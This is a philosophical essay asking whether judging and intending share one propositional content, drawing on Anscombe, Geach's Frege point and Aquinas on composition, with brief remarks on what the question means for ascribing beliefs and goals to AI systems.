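# Whether judging and intending share one propositional content, and what follows for ascribing beliefs and goals to AI systems

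## What judging and intending might have in common

Judging and intending are two attitudes that a person can take to something she may do. Ann, in a stuffy room, might judge that she will open the window and also intend to open it. Whether she opens it determines both whether her judgment was true and whether she carried out her intention. Some philosophers think that the two attitudes contain the same thought, that Ann opens the window, and differ only in the stance she takes to it. Others think that the thoughts themselves differ. The dispute draws heavily on the medieval theologian Thomas Aquinas and the logician Gottlob Frege, and a wave of work since about 2007 has reopened it.

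It seems that Ann could have either attitude without the other. Suppose her doctor has told her to keep the window shut because of the pollen. She resolves to obey, but from past experience she expects to give in. She then judges that she will open the window and intends not to. Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) ends with cases of this sort, in which "I am not going to" expresses an intention and "I am going to" expresses a belief. Or suppose that damp has swollen the window frame. Ann intends to open the window but has no idea whether it will budge, so she makes no judgment about whether she will open it.

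### One thought or two?

The same words can often express either attitude. When Ann says "I will open the window", she may be making a forecast or expressing an intention. Anscombe distinguished the two by how the speaker would justify what she said, rather than by intuition. If Ann was forecasting, she will cite evidence, such as having given in and opened it every afternoon this week, whereas if she was expressing an intention, she will more likely mention something she wants, such as fresh air. Anscombe also noticed that an expression of intention in the plain future tense can be false in two ways. Ann may be lying about what she intends, or she may mean it and then not do it. In the second case, her words turn out false much as a mistaken forecast does, which is some reason to think they had the same content as the forecast.

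If Ann tells her colleague Ben what she intends and he trusts her, it is natural to say that he now believes the very thing she intends, which is another reason to think that judging and intending share a content. The pattern looks general. Schmitz and Mras report in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a collection on this debate, that the philosopher Bertrand Russell started to extend the notion of a proposition to attitudes such as believing and desiring. Some later theories of speech acts, including John Searle's, similarly proposed that different acts can share a single content, as when someone asserts that Frank has closed the door, promises to close it, directs Frank to close it, or asks whether he did. It would be simpler if judging and intending fitted the same pattern. Frege, however, thought that imperative sentences contain orders, and that an order is not a thought.

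The first reason for doubt is grammatical. Ann judges *that she will open* the window, and she intends *to open* it. "That she will open the window" has a subject and a tense, and could stand alone as a sentence without the "that". "To open the window" has neither, and it is hard to see how it could be true or false. Peter Hanks, whom Schmitz and Mras discuss, draws on this contrast when he observes that reports of assertions characteristically take a that-clause and reports of orders a to-clause.

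Grammar can't settle whether judging and intending share one propositional content, though. "Ann expects to open the window" uses a to-clause to report something very like a belief, and "Ann intends that the window be open by noon" uses a that-clause to report an intention, which is stiff but grammatical. Linguists may also say that the infinitive has an unspoken subject, so that in "Ann intends to open the window" Ann is the subject of both "intends" and "open".

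A deeper doubt concerns how Ann thinks of herself. She might read on the office rota that the person at desk nine will open the window, and judge that this is so, without realising that desk nine is now hers. Her judgment would then be about herself without her knowing it. It is much harder to see how she could *intend* to open the window without knowing that she is the one who will open it. Anscombe discussed the judging half of this puzzle in later work on the word "I". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret Anscombe* repeats an example in which John Smith speaks of a man named in a will and does not know that he is speaking of himself. Someone who believes in a shared content can reply that Ann's judgment and intention share a first-personal content, which she would put as "I open the window", and that the rota case only shows that she can also make other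 judgments about herself. Whether this reply is good enough depends on what sort of thing a content is.

### The terms of the dispute

The *propositional content* of an attitude is what someone judges, supposes or asks, considered apart from the attitude she takes to it. In the example, it is that Ann opens the window. Philosophers call this content a proposition and use it to fill several roles. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structured Propositions* (1997), a proposition is what a German and an English speaker both say when one utters "Schnee ist weiss" and the other "Snow is white". It is also what people believe, doubt and know, and it is what is primarily true or false, since sentences are true or false only because they express propositions.

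A propositional attitude is an attitude to a proposition. Such attitudes matter outside philosophy because people constantly use them to explain and predict one another's behavior. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes*, Jay wants to avoid Sally and has just heard that she will be at the party. Anyone who knows this will predict that Jay will stay home. The prediction requires both a belief and a desire, and their contents must bear on each other.

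*Predication* is joining a predicate ("opens the window") to a subject ("Ann") to form something true or false, or fulfilled or unfulfilled. *Mental predication* is predication in thought. Philosophers disagree about whether someone commits herself to anything just by predicating.

*Force* is what makes an utterance or thought an assertion, a command or a question. "Ann is opening the window", "Ann, open the window!" and "Is Ann opening the window?" differ in force, but on the usual view they have the same content, or nearly. *Mood* is the grammatical mark of force, such as indicative or imperative. Philosophers also use the word for the corresponding difference between attitudes, treating judging as a sort of indicative thinking and intending as a sort of imperative thinking. The main reason for separating force from content is that a content can occur unasserted without changing, which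 Peter Geach called the Frege point. For example, when Ann says "If I open the window, the papers will blow about", she doesn't assert that she will open the window.

To assert a content is to put it forward as true, and judging is the counterpart of asserting in thought. Judging is an act that Ann performs at a moment, whereas belief is the lasting state she is usually in afterwards. An *intention* is a state of being settled on doing something, which wanting to do it doesn't require. Ann may spend all morning wanting to open the window and never settle on doing it. A *goal* is any outcome that a system is organised or disposed to bring about. A thermostat has a goal in this sense, though few people would say that it intends anything.

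### The shopping list

If Ann's two attitudes have the same content, the most common explanation of how they differ is *direction of fit*.

The standard illustration comes from section 32 of Anscombe's *Intention*. A man goes round a town with a shopping list, and a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. By the end, the two lists may be identical. Suppose both say "butter", but the basket contains margarine. The detective has made a mistake in his record, and he corrects it by changing the word. For the shopper, in Anscombe's words, "the mistake is not in the list but in the man's performance". It would be absurd for him to correct the list when his wife points out the margarine. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anscombe, Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret (1919–2001)* (1998), he has to change what is in the basket.

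The list has the same relation to what the man buys whether he wrote it himself, as an expression of his intention, or his wife gave it to him as an order. The detective's record has a different relation to what the man buys.

An attitude's direction of fit depends on whether a mismatch with the world is a fault in the attitude or in what someone does or what happens. If Ann never opens the window that afternoon, her judgment that she would open it was mistaken, and the sensible thing is to give it up. With her intention to open it, the fault, if there is one, is that she failed to act on it, and this does not make the intention itself mistaken. Philosophers say that belief has a mind-to-world direction of fit, because the mind should conform to the world, and that intention has a world-to-mind direction.

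When an intention fails, the fault can lie with what the person did or with the world. On Searle's account, as Kissine (2007) reports it, the person is responsible when a belief fails to fit the world, while the world is responsible when a desire or intention is unsatisfied, at least from that person's point of view. Anscombe spoke of a mistake in performance, which is narrower. Suppose Ann intends to open the window. If she absent-mindedly opens the door instead, she has made a mistake in performance. If she heaves at the window's swollen frame and it stays shut, she has made no mistake, but her intention has still failed. The broader formula, "what is done or happens", covers both cases.

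It is also doubtful that Anscombe meant the example in the way most later writers use it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites her first among the sources for sorting attitudes into belief-like and desire-like camps by direction of fit. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that reading began with Searle in 1975, and the passage is about two ways of knowing what happens, by recording it correctly and by intentionally doing it, rather than about beliefs and desires. On the later reading, Ann has two mental states with opposite directions of fit. On the Stanford reading, the difference lies in how she knows that she is opening the window, which can be either by noticing it or by doing it on purpose.

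Even taken in the later way, direction of fit leaves two things open. It doesn't pick out intention, since wishes and hopes have the same direction: Ann can wish that it would rain, and be disappointed, without being settled on doing anything. Nor does the example prove that the two attitudes share a content. What the shopper's paper and the detective's paper certainly share is the word "butter". Spelled out, one may amount to "buy butter" and the other to "he bought butter", and whether those have a common content is exactly what is in dispute. (Some philosophers, among them Sobel and Copp (2001), in *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*, reject the use of the notion to tell belief from desire in the first place.)

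### What joins Ann to opening

The word "butter", alone on a scrap of paper in the street, is neither right nor wrong about anything. It can match or fail to match a shopping basket only if somebody uses it as a record or an instruction. The same holds for longer lists. The list "Ann, opening, the window" is neither true nor false, although it names everything that the thought that Ann opens the window seems to be about. The problem of *the unity of the proposition* is to explain what joins the items, and how it turns a list into something that represents the world as being a certain way.

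Russell gave the problem its classic form in 1903, in a passage that Schmitz and Mras quote. Analysis seems to divide the proposition that A differs from B into three constituents: A, difference, and B. But a list of these constituents is not the proposition, because difference relates A to B in the proposition and is only another item in the list. Adding an item to connect the others doesn't help. "Ann, opening, the window, joining" is a longer list, and now joining needs something to connect it to the rest. The order in which the constituents are joined also matters, since "Jason loves Patty" and "Patty loves Jason" have the same constituents, but one can be true without the other.

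Not every theory of propositions faces the problem in this form. On one account, a proposition has no such parts and is just the set of possible worlds, or ways things could have been, in which it is true. Ann's judgment and her intention would then easily share a content, since the worlds in which her judgment is true are the worlds in which she does what she intends. But sets of worlds are too coarse to be what people believe. Every necessary truth is true in all possible worlds, so on this account all necessary truths are the same proposition. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, anyone who believes that 1+1=2 would thereby believe that there is no greatest natural number. Results like this led many philosophers to structured propositions, which are complex entities with constituents and something that binds them together.

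If contents have structure, Ann's judgment and her intention can match the same outcomes and still differ in content. They share a content only if both have the same constituents, joined in the same way. Whether judging and intending share a content therefore depends on how predication joins those constituents.

In the debate that Schmitz and Mras review, Scott Soames holds that Ann can join opening the window to herself in thought without taking any position on whether she opens it; judging is a further act. This neutral joining could be part of an intention as well as a judgment. Hanks objects that a thought which takes no position on how things are could not represent them correctly or incorrectly, and so could not be true or false. If he is right, joining the parts of Ann's judgment already commits her to things being so. Her intention could then hardly contain the same act, because in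 the pollen case she would be judging that she will keep the window shut when she expects the opposite.

### Four answers

Philosophers have given, or could give, four main answers to the question about Ann.

- Ann performs one neutral act of predication, joining opening the window to herself, and a mood added to it makes the result a judgment or an intention.
- Ann joins herself to opening the window in one way when she judges and in another way when she intends, so that no complete content is common to both.
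- Ann's intention has no proposition as its content, because what she intends is an action, to open the window; *Propositionalism about intention* (2020) contains an argument that this should be the default view and that the burden of proof lies on those who think intentions are attitudes to propositions.
- One of the attitudes is really a form of the other, as it would be if intending to open the window were a special way of believing that one will.

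Anyone who says that an AI system believes a window is shut and has the goal of opening it also needs to know whether beliefs and goals can share a content. If they can, finding a representation of an open window inside the system doesn't settle whether the system believes the window is open or is trying to open it. If they can't, a method that reliably identifies the system's beliefs may miss its goals entirely.

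## Geach's separation of predication from assertion

In his *Begriffsschrift* (1879), Frege put two strokes in front of every judgment. The horizontal one, the content stroke, introduces what someone might judge. The short vertical one at its left end, the judgment stroke, shows that the writer takes that content to be true. Suppose Ben writes "Ann has opened the window" in this notation. With the vertical stroke, he asserts that she has opened it. If he erases that stroke, the content stays the same, but he no longer says whether he thinks it is true.

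Frege wanted to reserve a single sign for assertion. Rauzy (2021), in *Leibniz on the Frege Point*, quotes Frege's demand that signs for relations lose any *assertoric force*, both in his own notation and in that of the mathematician Giuseppe Peano.

Peter Geach thought that philosophers had made serious mistakes by ignoring the separation of predication from assertion. He had translated Frege and was married to Anscombe, though Kenny (2015), in *Peter Thomas Geach*, recalls that he could take offence when people assumed he agreed with her. Geach (1965), in *Assertion*, argued for the Frege point, that a thought may have the same content whether or not one assents to it. He insisted that one can accept this without accepting Frege's more disputed theories, such as that sentences name objects called truth-values, because Frege had made the point years before developing them.

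Geach defined a "proposition" as a form of words that puts something forward for consideration. He suggested "propositional content" as a name for the abstract object that other philosophers call a proposition. Rauzy notes that, despite his definition, Geach often used "proposition" for the content itself. This does little harm when the examples are sentences, but a thought is not a form of words, so the step from sentences to thoughts needs a separate argument.

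### The argument from modus ponens

Modus ponens is the pattern of inference "if p, then q; p; therefore q". Ben, out in the corridor, might reason like this:

1. If Ann has opened the window, her papers are on the floor.
2. Ann has opened the window.
3. So her papers are on the floor.

In the second line, Ben asserts that Ann has opened the window. In the first line he uses the same words without asserting this, and he could accept that line while being sure that the window was shut. Ben's argument is plainly valid, so the words mean the same in both lines. If their meaning changed, the argument would equivocate, as it would if Ben argued that if Ann is at the bank her feet are wet, that she is at the bank, and that her feet are therefore wet, but meant a riverbank the first time and a place that lends money the second. Since the meaning is the same in both lines, asserting the words in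 the second adds nothing to what they mean.

English sometimes changes the wording between the two lines, as when Ann says "if I *open* the window" but "I *will open* the window". Geach dismissed such changes as quirks of idiom. One could also resist the argument by denying that the if-clause contains what Ben later asserts. Schmitz and Mras report François Recanati's view that a speaker only simulates asserting in an if-clause.

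Sentences with "or" support the same conclusion. If Ben says "Either Ann has opened the window or the heating has failed", he asserts neither half. Yet whether his statement is true depends on whether at least one half is true, so the halves must be true or false without anyone asserting them. Geach used this against a view common in Oxford at the time, that a sentence is true or false only when someone uses it to make a statement. A defender of that view might reply that the halves are not true or false now, but would be if someone stated them separately. This reply works only if the halves would keep their present sense when stated, and anyone who grants that has no good reason to refuse to call them true or false now, a refusal Geach called a "conventionalist sulk", borrowing Antony Flew's phrase.

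Geach argued that even a conjunction is a single proposition that can occur without being asserted. As Schmitz and Mras point out, someone who says that it rained and the streets got wet does seem to assert both things. From such cases, John Stuart Mill concluded that a conjunction is no more a kind of proposition than a team of horses is a kind of horse. Geach replied by putting the conjunction after "if". When Ben says "If Ann has opened the window and the wind is up, her papers are on the floor", he asserts neither conjunct, and the two together form a single condition.

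### Ryle's licence to infer

The Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle had drawn nearly the opposite conclusion from the same pattern of inference. An "unasserted statement" sounded to him like a contradiction, so he denied that the if-clause and the later assertion were two occurrences of one statement. He thought the clauses of a conditional only specify possible statements, and are no more statements themselves than a licence to export bicycles is a bicycle. He even thought English would be clearer if speakers had to change the mood or word order of a clause after "if".

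Geach blamed the apparent paradox on the word "statement". The paradox disappears if we call the clauses propositions, because a speaker can put a proposition forward for consideration without asserting it.

Ryle also took "if p, then q" to be a licence to infer "q" from "p", rather than a premise alongside "p". He feared that treating it as a premise would start a regress of the kind Lewis Carroll made famous. If Ben needs to add "if p, then q" before he can infer "q" from "p", then it seems he must also add "if both p and if p then q, then q" before he can infer "q" from those two premises, and so on forever. Geach answered that the regress never starts, because the step from both premises to "q" is already valid and needs no third premise. He added that the step from "p" alone to "q" is not in general logically valid, and no licence can make it so.

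Ryle could say that his licences were only meant to entitle people to draw conclusions, not to confer logical validity, but his account would still have trouble with conditionals that themselves follow "if". Ben may say, "If it's true that her papers blow about if she opens the window, Ann should buy a paperweight." He issues no licence with the inner conditional, because he is only considering whether it is true. Geach went on to raise the same problem for accounts of single words.

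### Why no ordinary word asserts

If asserting is not part of a sentence's meaning, no word in the sentence should be able to make it an assertion. Geach tests a word by checking whether it can occur in an if-clause with its meaning unchanged. If it can, it has no assertoric force of its own.

Adding "it is true that" to a sentence does not mark it as asserted, even though people who assert something want others to take it as true. Ben can say "If it is true that Ann has opened the window, her papers are on the floor" without asserting that she has opened it. Geach pointed out that Frege himself, in the *Begriffsschrift*, mistakenly treated his assertion sign as a predicate common to all judgments, meaning roughly "is a fact". Frege later gave up trying to explain it as a predicate, or as any other sort of sign. The assertion sign shows that the writer is asserting the content and, unlike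 every other logical sign that isn't superfluous, does not change that content.

The verb "exists" also contributes to the content of a sentence, whether or not anyone judges the sentence to be true. David Hume held instead that judging that God exists adds only belief to the idea of God, not a second idea. (Étienne Gilson found a similar doctrine in Aquinas, wrongly in Geach's opinion.) But one can say "Either there is a Loch Ness monster or many observers have been unreliable" without believing in the monster. Even when nobody asserts it, "there is a monster" differs in content from the phrase "a monster", which is neither true nor false.

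The "is" in "Ann is better at chess than Frank" is even easier to rule out as a sign of assertion. It also occurs in if-clauses, which the speaker doesn't assert, and "Ann surpasses Frank at chess" means the same without it. Russian and classical Greek don't require such a verb.

Geach mainly opposed the idea that a predicate itself carries assertoric force. Philosophers had long explained a predicate as what someone asserts of a subject, and Geach admitted that he had once done so too. Kenny quotes his later description of the confusion as a "monstrous and unholy union" between what a predicate means and a sentence's assertoric force. To keep the two apart, Kenny explains, Geach called an expression such as "opened the window" a *predicable* because it can attach to a subject, and a *predicate* only when it is attached to one in a proposition. In "If Ann opened the window, she forgot the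 pollen", it is attached to "Ann" and so is a predicate, but the speaker does not assert it of her. The same predicate can also occur in a question.

P. F. Strawson had defended a more careful version of this idea in *Individuals* (1959). He accepted that propositions sometimes occur unasserted, but he took their asserted occurrences to be primary and could then define a predicate as the term that gives a proposition its assertoric force in those cases. Geach objected that a speaker can predicate a term negatively even when making an assertion. If Ben asserts that Ann did *not* open the window, he attaches "opened the window" to her without asserting it of her. Strawson could hardly call this use secondary too, because nobody can understand "opened the window" without understanding "did not open the window".

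Geach also used negation as his own test for telling predicates from subjects. Negating the predicate of "Ann opened the window" gives "Ann did not open the window", which negates the whole proposition. "Ann" cannot be negated in the same way, because there is no such person as not-Ann, whose opening the window would make the original false. The test needs a genuine subject. "Someone opened the window" and "Someone did not open the window" can both be true, so neither negates the other, but a follower of Frege will say that "someone" is not a subject at all.

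A few expressions are exceptions to the if-clause test. If Ben asks "Is Frank aware of the fact that Ann has opened the window?", he asserts that she has opened it, even though he is asking a question. Putting "if" in front of such a sentence doesn't cancel the assertion either. Geach called these cases double-barrelled. In his view, "Frank is aware of the fact that Ann has opened the window" makes two assertions, that Frank is convinced she has opened it and that she has, and a careful speaker would make them separately. Apart from these cases, a listener or reader can tell only that a sentence is probably an assertion if it is not part of a longer one.

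### Calling an act bad

Geach first used the point in moral philosophy and the philosophy of action. In *Ascriptivism*, Geach (1960) criticised philosophers who held that to say someone did something intentionally is to hold her responsible for it, which is a quasi-moral attitude and so neither true nor false. One of his objections was that people can hold someone responsible for an act without thinking it intentional. He told of a community that punished even accidental killing. A man fell out of a coconut palm and broke a bystander's neck, and the dead man's brother demanded the culprit's life. The chief told the brother to climb the tree and fall on the culprit, but the brother declined. He still held the man responsible, but he evidently knew the difference between falling on someone intentionally and falling on someone by accident.

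Geach's more general objection was that these philosophers had confused *calling* a thing something with *predicating* something of it. If Ben says "Ann opened the window intentionally", he may be blaming her. If he says "If Ann opened the window intentionally, she had forgotten the pollen", he predicates the same thing of her act without blaming her. Calling is therefore predicating plus asserting, and an account of calling alone doesn't explain the predicate. Geach concluded that calling an act intentional describes how it was caused. This conclusion concerns what other people say of Ann and leaves open the content of her own intention.

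The same objection applies to theories on which calling an act bad is condemning it rather than describing it. In Geach's example, a father reasons that if it is bad to do something, it is bad to get your little brother to do it. He adds that it is bad to torment the cat, and concludes that it is bad to get your little brother to torment the cat. The reasoning is valid only if "bad" means the same throughout. But the father condemns nothing in the first premise, since he hasn't yet mentioned any particular act. Geach argued similarly against J. L. Austin, who had held that someone who says "I know" gives his hearers a guarantee rather than describing himself.

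This argument mainly shifts the burden of proof to those who think something other than a proposition can serve as a premise. Geach allowed that they might explain how, but complained that almost nobody except Richard Hare had tried. Hare held that condemnations, like commands, guide action, and that commands stand in logical relations although they are not propositions. Geach thought no logic of commands Hare had offered could handle the father's reasoning. But if Hare was right that commands have a logic of their own, the validity of an inference would not by itself show that all its premises are propositions, and commands resemble intentions more closely than assertions do.

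### Judging as saying in one's heart

Geach's fullest account of judgment is in *Mental Acts* (1957), which Kenny describes as a sustained attack on behaviourism and on the empiricist account of how people form concepts. Geach held that a concept is an ability people exercise in acts of judgment. Ann has the concept of a window if she can judge that a window is open or needs cleaning, and she shows this mainly, though not only, by using words intelligently. Geach took these acts to be episodes, and he rejected Ryle's view that reporting one is really saying how the person would behave in various circumstances.

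To explain how a judgment holds together, Geach adapted a theory of Russell's in which judging relates a mind to the several things the judgment is about. Geach replaced those things with what he called Ideas, the exercises of concepts that make up the act of judging. Suppose Ben judges that some woman is opening some window. On Geach's proposal, Ben's Idea of a woman stands to his Idea of a window in a relation that corresponds to opening but is not itself opening. For any relation R between things, Geach wrote the corresponding relation between Ideas as §(R), leaving "§" undefined. The judgment is more than a list of Ideas because the Ideas actually stand in a relation, and that relation is not a further Idea. But because "§" is undefined, the proposal labels what joins the Ideas more than it explains it.

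Geach tried to make up for this by modelling judging on saying. In the Psalms, the fool "said in his heart" that there is no God, and Geach took such phrases as a guide to the concept of judgment, which he thought extends the concept of saying by analogy. He thought the analogy had limits, because spoken words come one after another, but it makes no sense to ask in what order the Ideas in a judgment come, or how long the judgment lasts.

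Someone might similarly model intending on giving oneself an order. That would not settle whether Ann's judgment and her intention share a content, because it would leave open whether assertions and orders share one. Elsewhere in the book, Geach held that the time a tensed judgment refers to comes from the sensory setting in which a person makes the judgment and is not part of what she judges. If he was right, the missing tense in "to open the window" is not evidence of a difference in content, though the infinitive's missing subject would still need explaining.

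It remains unclear whether judging is a neutral thought with assent added. In *Ethics*, Spinoza describes a child who imagines a winged horse and perceives nothing else. Because nothing in the child's mind excludes the horse's existence, the child takes the horse to be present and cannot doubt it. Spinoza was arguing against Descartes, who traced error to a will that assents to more than the intellect understands. Spinoza held that assent needs no separate act of will, because to perceive a winged horse is already to affirm that the horse has wings. On his account, an adult suspends judgment by perceiving that her idea is inadequate, not by freely withholding assent.

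Geach used the example of the child to suggest that perhaps a thought is assertoric unless it occurs only as part of a more complicated thought, just as a sentence standing alone usually counts as an assertion. Rauzy points out that *Mental Acts* already contained something like this principle. Jonathan Bennett, whom Rauzy also discusses, reads Spinoza as holding the stronger view that an idea simply is a belief. Geach called his suggestion a neat solution but didn't insist on it, and said he would give it up rather than the Frege point if he had to choose.

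He didn't have to choose, because the suggestion is compatible with the Frege point. The boy could later think "If there is a winged horse, it needs a large stable", and the same content would occur without his assent. But the suggestion changes what a shared content would have to be like. If Ann's intention contains the thought that she opens the window, and thoughts are assertoric when they stand alone, then something in the intention must remove the assent, as "if" does in a conditional. Otherwise she could not intend to open the window without judging that she will, yet in the swollen-frame case she has the intention without the judgment. Spinoza's own doctrine doesn't help with intending, since he warned readers that by "will" he meant the power to affirm and deny, not desire.

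### From unasserted to intended

When Ann says "If I open the window, the papers will blow about", she neither asserts that she will open it nor expresses an intention to do so. People also leave a content unasserted when they suppose it or ask whether it is true, but leaving it unasserted does not amount to intending anything. Geach's argument compares asserting a content with not asserting it and does not consider intending.

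Schmitz and Mras adopt Peter Hanks's distinction between two versions of the separation between force and content. On the *constitutive* version, a proposition has no force of its own, and force comes from an additional act. On the *taxonomic* version, people can assert, order or intend the same proposition. The modus ponens argument doesn't quite establish the constitutive version, since a thought might have force and lose it when it becomes part of a larger thought. The argument gives no direct support to the taxonomic version, which Frege rejected for orders.

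To reach a shared content from Geach's starting point, one could argue as follows:

1. What Ann judges, when she judges that she will open the window, is something she can also merely suppose.
2. What Ann intends, when she intends to open the window, is that same thing she can merely suppose.
3. So what she judges and what she intends are the same.

Geach's argument supports the first line. The second line is the further premise, which requires that Ann's intention, setting aside her being settled on acting, has exactly the same remainder as her judgment, setting aside her taking it to be true. Someone who thinks that Ann intends an action, and not that something be the case, will deny this. Geach also remarks that desire has an opposite attitude, aversion, while belief has none. This is some reason to expect that wanting and believing differ in structure, though it doesn't show that their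 contents differ.

A similar argument from inference doesn't supply the further premise. Suppose Ann accepts that if she opens the window, the papers will blow about. In the swollen frame case, she intends to open it but makes no judgment about whether she will, so she isn't entitled to conclude that the papers will blow about. In the pollen case, she intends to keep the window shut but judges that she will open it, so she should conclude that they will. In both cases, the conclusion depends on what she judges. This doesn't prove that her intention has a different content, since supposing that she opens the window wouldn't entitle her to the conclusion either. But Ben's two uses of a sentence had to have the same meaning because his inference would otherwise equivocate, and that reason doesn't apply to Ann's intention, which isn't a premise of her inference.

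A better candidate would be an inference that starts from an intention. Ann intends to open the window, sees that she will open it only if she moves the plant on the sill, and so intends to move the plant. If this inference is valid, her first intention and her belief about the plant must share something. But they might share only the action of opening the window, not the whole proposition that Ann opens it.

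## Aquinas on composing and dividing

Geach's argument shows that Ben can think that Ann has opened the window without asserting it, but it doesn't explain how he joins opening the window to Ann. Aquinas, writing in the thirteenth century, called this joining *composition*, and its negative counterpart, in which Ben thinks that Ann has *not* opened the window, *division*. Composing could also be part of intending if it falls short of judging, but it hardly could be if it is already judging, as the pollen case showed.

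### Grasping, composing and reasoning

Aquinas's main account is in Aquinas and Cajetan's *perihermenias I* (1962), a translation of the commentary on Aristotle's *On Interpretation* that he began and Cardinal Cajetan finished. Aquinas himself wrote the prologue and the lessons on how sentences come to be true or false. In the prologue, he follows Aristotle and distinguishes three operations of the intellect:

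- *Simple understanding* is grasping what something is, such as what a window is or what it is to be open.
- *Composing and dividing* is thinking that the window is open, or that it isn't.
- *Reasoning* is getting from something one knows to something one didn't know before.

Ann can't think that the window is shut without some grasp of windows and of being shut. She also has to take something to be true, such as that the window is shut, before she can infer that the room will stay stuffy. Aquinas thought Aristotle's books on logic followed the same order. The *Categories* deals with simple concepts, *On Interpretation* with affirmative and negative statements, and the *Prior Analytics* and later books with inference.

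Neither "window" nor "open" is true or false on its own. Aristotle's example was "goat-stag", the name of an animal that doesn't exist. Someone who says the word has said nothing true or false unless they add "is" or "is not". The composition can be implicit, as when somebody asks what swims in the sea and gets the true answer "Fish". Aquinas says that we understand the verb from the question. He says something similar about verbs in the first and second person, which can make a complete sentence in Latin because the listener knows the subject.

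Aquinas holds that dividing, like composing, gives us something true or false. This may seem odd, since dividing something leaves us with its parts, and the separate concepts are neither true nor false. But the thought that the window isn't open is in itself a composition, because the thinker has to bring two concepts together to compare them. We call it a division because it represents the window and being open as separate. Aquinas compares this to a statue of Hercules, which is bronze in itself but a man as a likeness.

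### Why truth comes with composing

People also call gold true or false, and Aristotle held that a sense is always true about its own special objects, as sight is about colours. These examples raise the question of why truth should require composition. Aquinas answers by distinguishing being true from knowing the truth. When Ann sees the colour of the window frame, her sight matches the frame, but only her intellect can know that it matches. To know that a thought matches its object is to judge that things are, or are not, a certain way, and Aquinas says that judging this is composing or dividing. He also discusses this question in *De veritate* 1.3 and *Summa Theologiae* I 16.2.

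God is a harder case because Aquinas believed that God knows every truth and that nothing in God is composite. He concluded that God knows without composing anything, and that God knows even the compositions humans make in this simple way. He compared this to how people understand material things without having material thoughts.

In question 85 of the *Summa*'s first part, *The Mode and Order of Intellective Understanding*, Aquinas asks whether our intellect understands by composing and dividing. In his early commentary on the *Sentences*, a standard theological textbook, he gives a reason to think it must. He says that our knowledge comes from things whose being is composite, and that we can grasp this being only by composing and dividing (quoted in Vargas Della Casa 2013, *Thomas Aquinas on the Apprehension of Being*). Such a thing has its being because a form is joined to matter, or some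 further feature to a subject.

If this is right, composing is how humans know that Ann opens the window, not part of what they know. God would know the same thing without composing. Two attitudes could therefore concern the same thing even if only one of them involved composing.

### Is composing already judging?

Some of Aquinas's wording suggests that composing is itself judging. He equates judging that something is so with composing, and he says that "to be" or "not to be", added to a name, expresses a judgment. In *Quaestiones disputatae de veritate*, q. 14, where he asks what it is to believe, he also describes the intellect as composing and dividing *by* affirming and denying. *Question Fourteen* prints the Latin, "componit et dividit, affirmando vel negando", beside an English translation. If people compose by affirming, it seems that they cannot compose without affirming something.

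The rest of Aquinas's discussion of belief supports the opposite view. He says the intellect is not by itself more inclined to adhere to a composition than to the corresponding division. It adheres to one of them only if the will or what it understands moves it to do so. He distinguishes five conditions a person may be in as a result. Suppose Ben is in the corridor, wondering whether Ann has opened the window.

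- If he has no evidence, or the evidence on each side seems equal, he is in *doubt*.
- If he hears papers rustling, he may accept that she has opened it but still fear that she hasn't. He then has an *opinion*.
- If he saw that something was true as soon as he grasped its terms, he would have *understanding*. Aquinas reserves this for first principles, so Ben can't have it about the window.
- If he had traced a conclusion back to such principles, he would have *scientific knowledge*, which is again more than he can have here.
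- If Ann calls out that she has opened it, and he takes her word because that seems the right thing to do, he has *belief*. What he understands isn't enough to settle the matter, so his will settles it.

To *assent* is to hold firmly to one side as true. People assent when they understand, know or believe something, but not when they doubt it or merely have an opinion. In scientific knowledge, thinking the matter through produces the assent, and the thinking then ends, whereas in belief the will produces the assent, and the person may go on thinking. Aquinas mainly had religious faith in mind, but he also used the example of believing what someone says.

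Doubt is better evidence than opinion that composing is neutral. Ben is in doubt about something definite, whether Ann has opened the window, and it is hard to see how he could be without putting her and opening the window together in thought. Opinion is weaker evidence because Aquinas's standard for assent is so high. Most people today would say that when Ben hears the rustling, he already believes Ann has opened the window. Someone who thinks that composing is judging can call Ben's opinion a hesitant judgment. But they would have to say something less natural about his doubt, perhaps that he has two concepts in mind and is asking how they are related.

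Aquinas's remarks on conditionals provide similar evidence. He accepts a point made by the ancient commentator Aspasius, that the parts of a compound sentence such as "If the sun shines over the earth, it is day" signify in the way an affirmation does. He also says that a conditional signifies something as true only on a supposition. Someone who utters this one doesn't assert that the sun is shining. So an "affirmation" here seems to be a sentence that joins a predicate to a subject, whether or not anyone asserts it. If Aquinas meant the same sort of affirming when he wrote that we compose by affirming, then composing doesn't require assent. But one passage is limited support for this reading, particularly since Aquinas was discussing how to define speech, not what it is to think.

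A neutral composition would be close to the neutral predication that Soames defends. It would have to be compatible with Aquinas's claim that truth first arises with composing, which he explained in terms of judgment. One could use his own distinction between being true and being known to be true. Perhaps the thought that Ben merely entertains can be true, as sight can be, although Ben doesn't know that it is true until he judges.

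### The verb "is" and the mental word

In "The window is open", the *copula* "is" joins the predicate to the subject. Aquinas held that "is" primarily signifies that something is actual, and signifies composition only as a consequence. Klima (2002), in *Aquinas' Theory of the Copula and the Analogy of Being*, explains this by attributing to Aquinas an *inherence theory* of predication, on which a predicate is true of something just when the form or feature it signifies in that thing exists. "Socrates is wise" is true if and only if Socrates's wisdom exists, and "Homer is blind" is true if and only if Homer's blindness exists. Blindness is a lack of sight, however, so it exists only in a lesser sense, which depends on the mind as well as on how things are.

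On Klima's reading, the copula has two functions. In "Socrates is wise", it signifies the existence of Socrates's wisdom. It also signifies composition and truth, because it signifies the existence of what the whole sentence expresses, that Socrates is wise. Klima acknowledges that Aquinas never explicitly discusses what a whole proposition signifies, so this part of the theory is a reconstruction.

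Even if "is" signifies truth, it seems that someone can use it to join a predicate to a subject without taking the result to be true, since, as Geach noted, "is" also occurs in if-clauses. Klima's account covers what must exist for a sentence to be true. These conditions are the same whether or not anyone asserts the sentence, so the account leaves open whether composing is judging.

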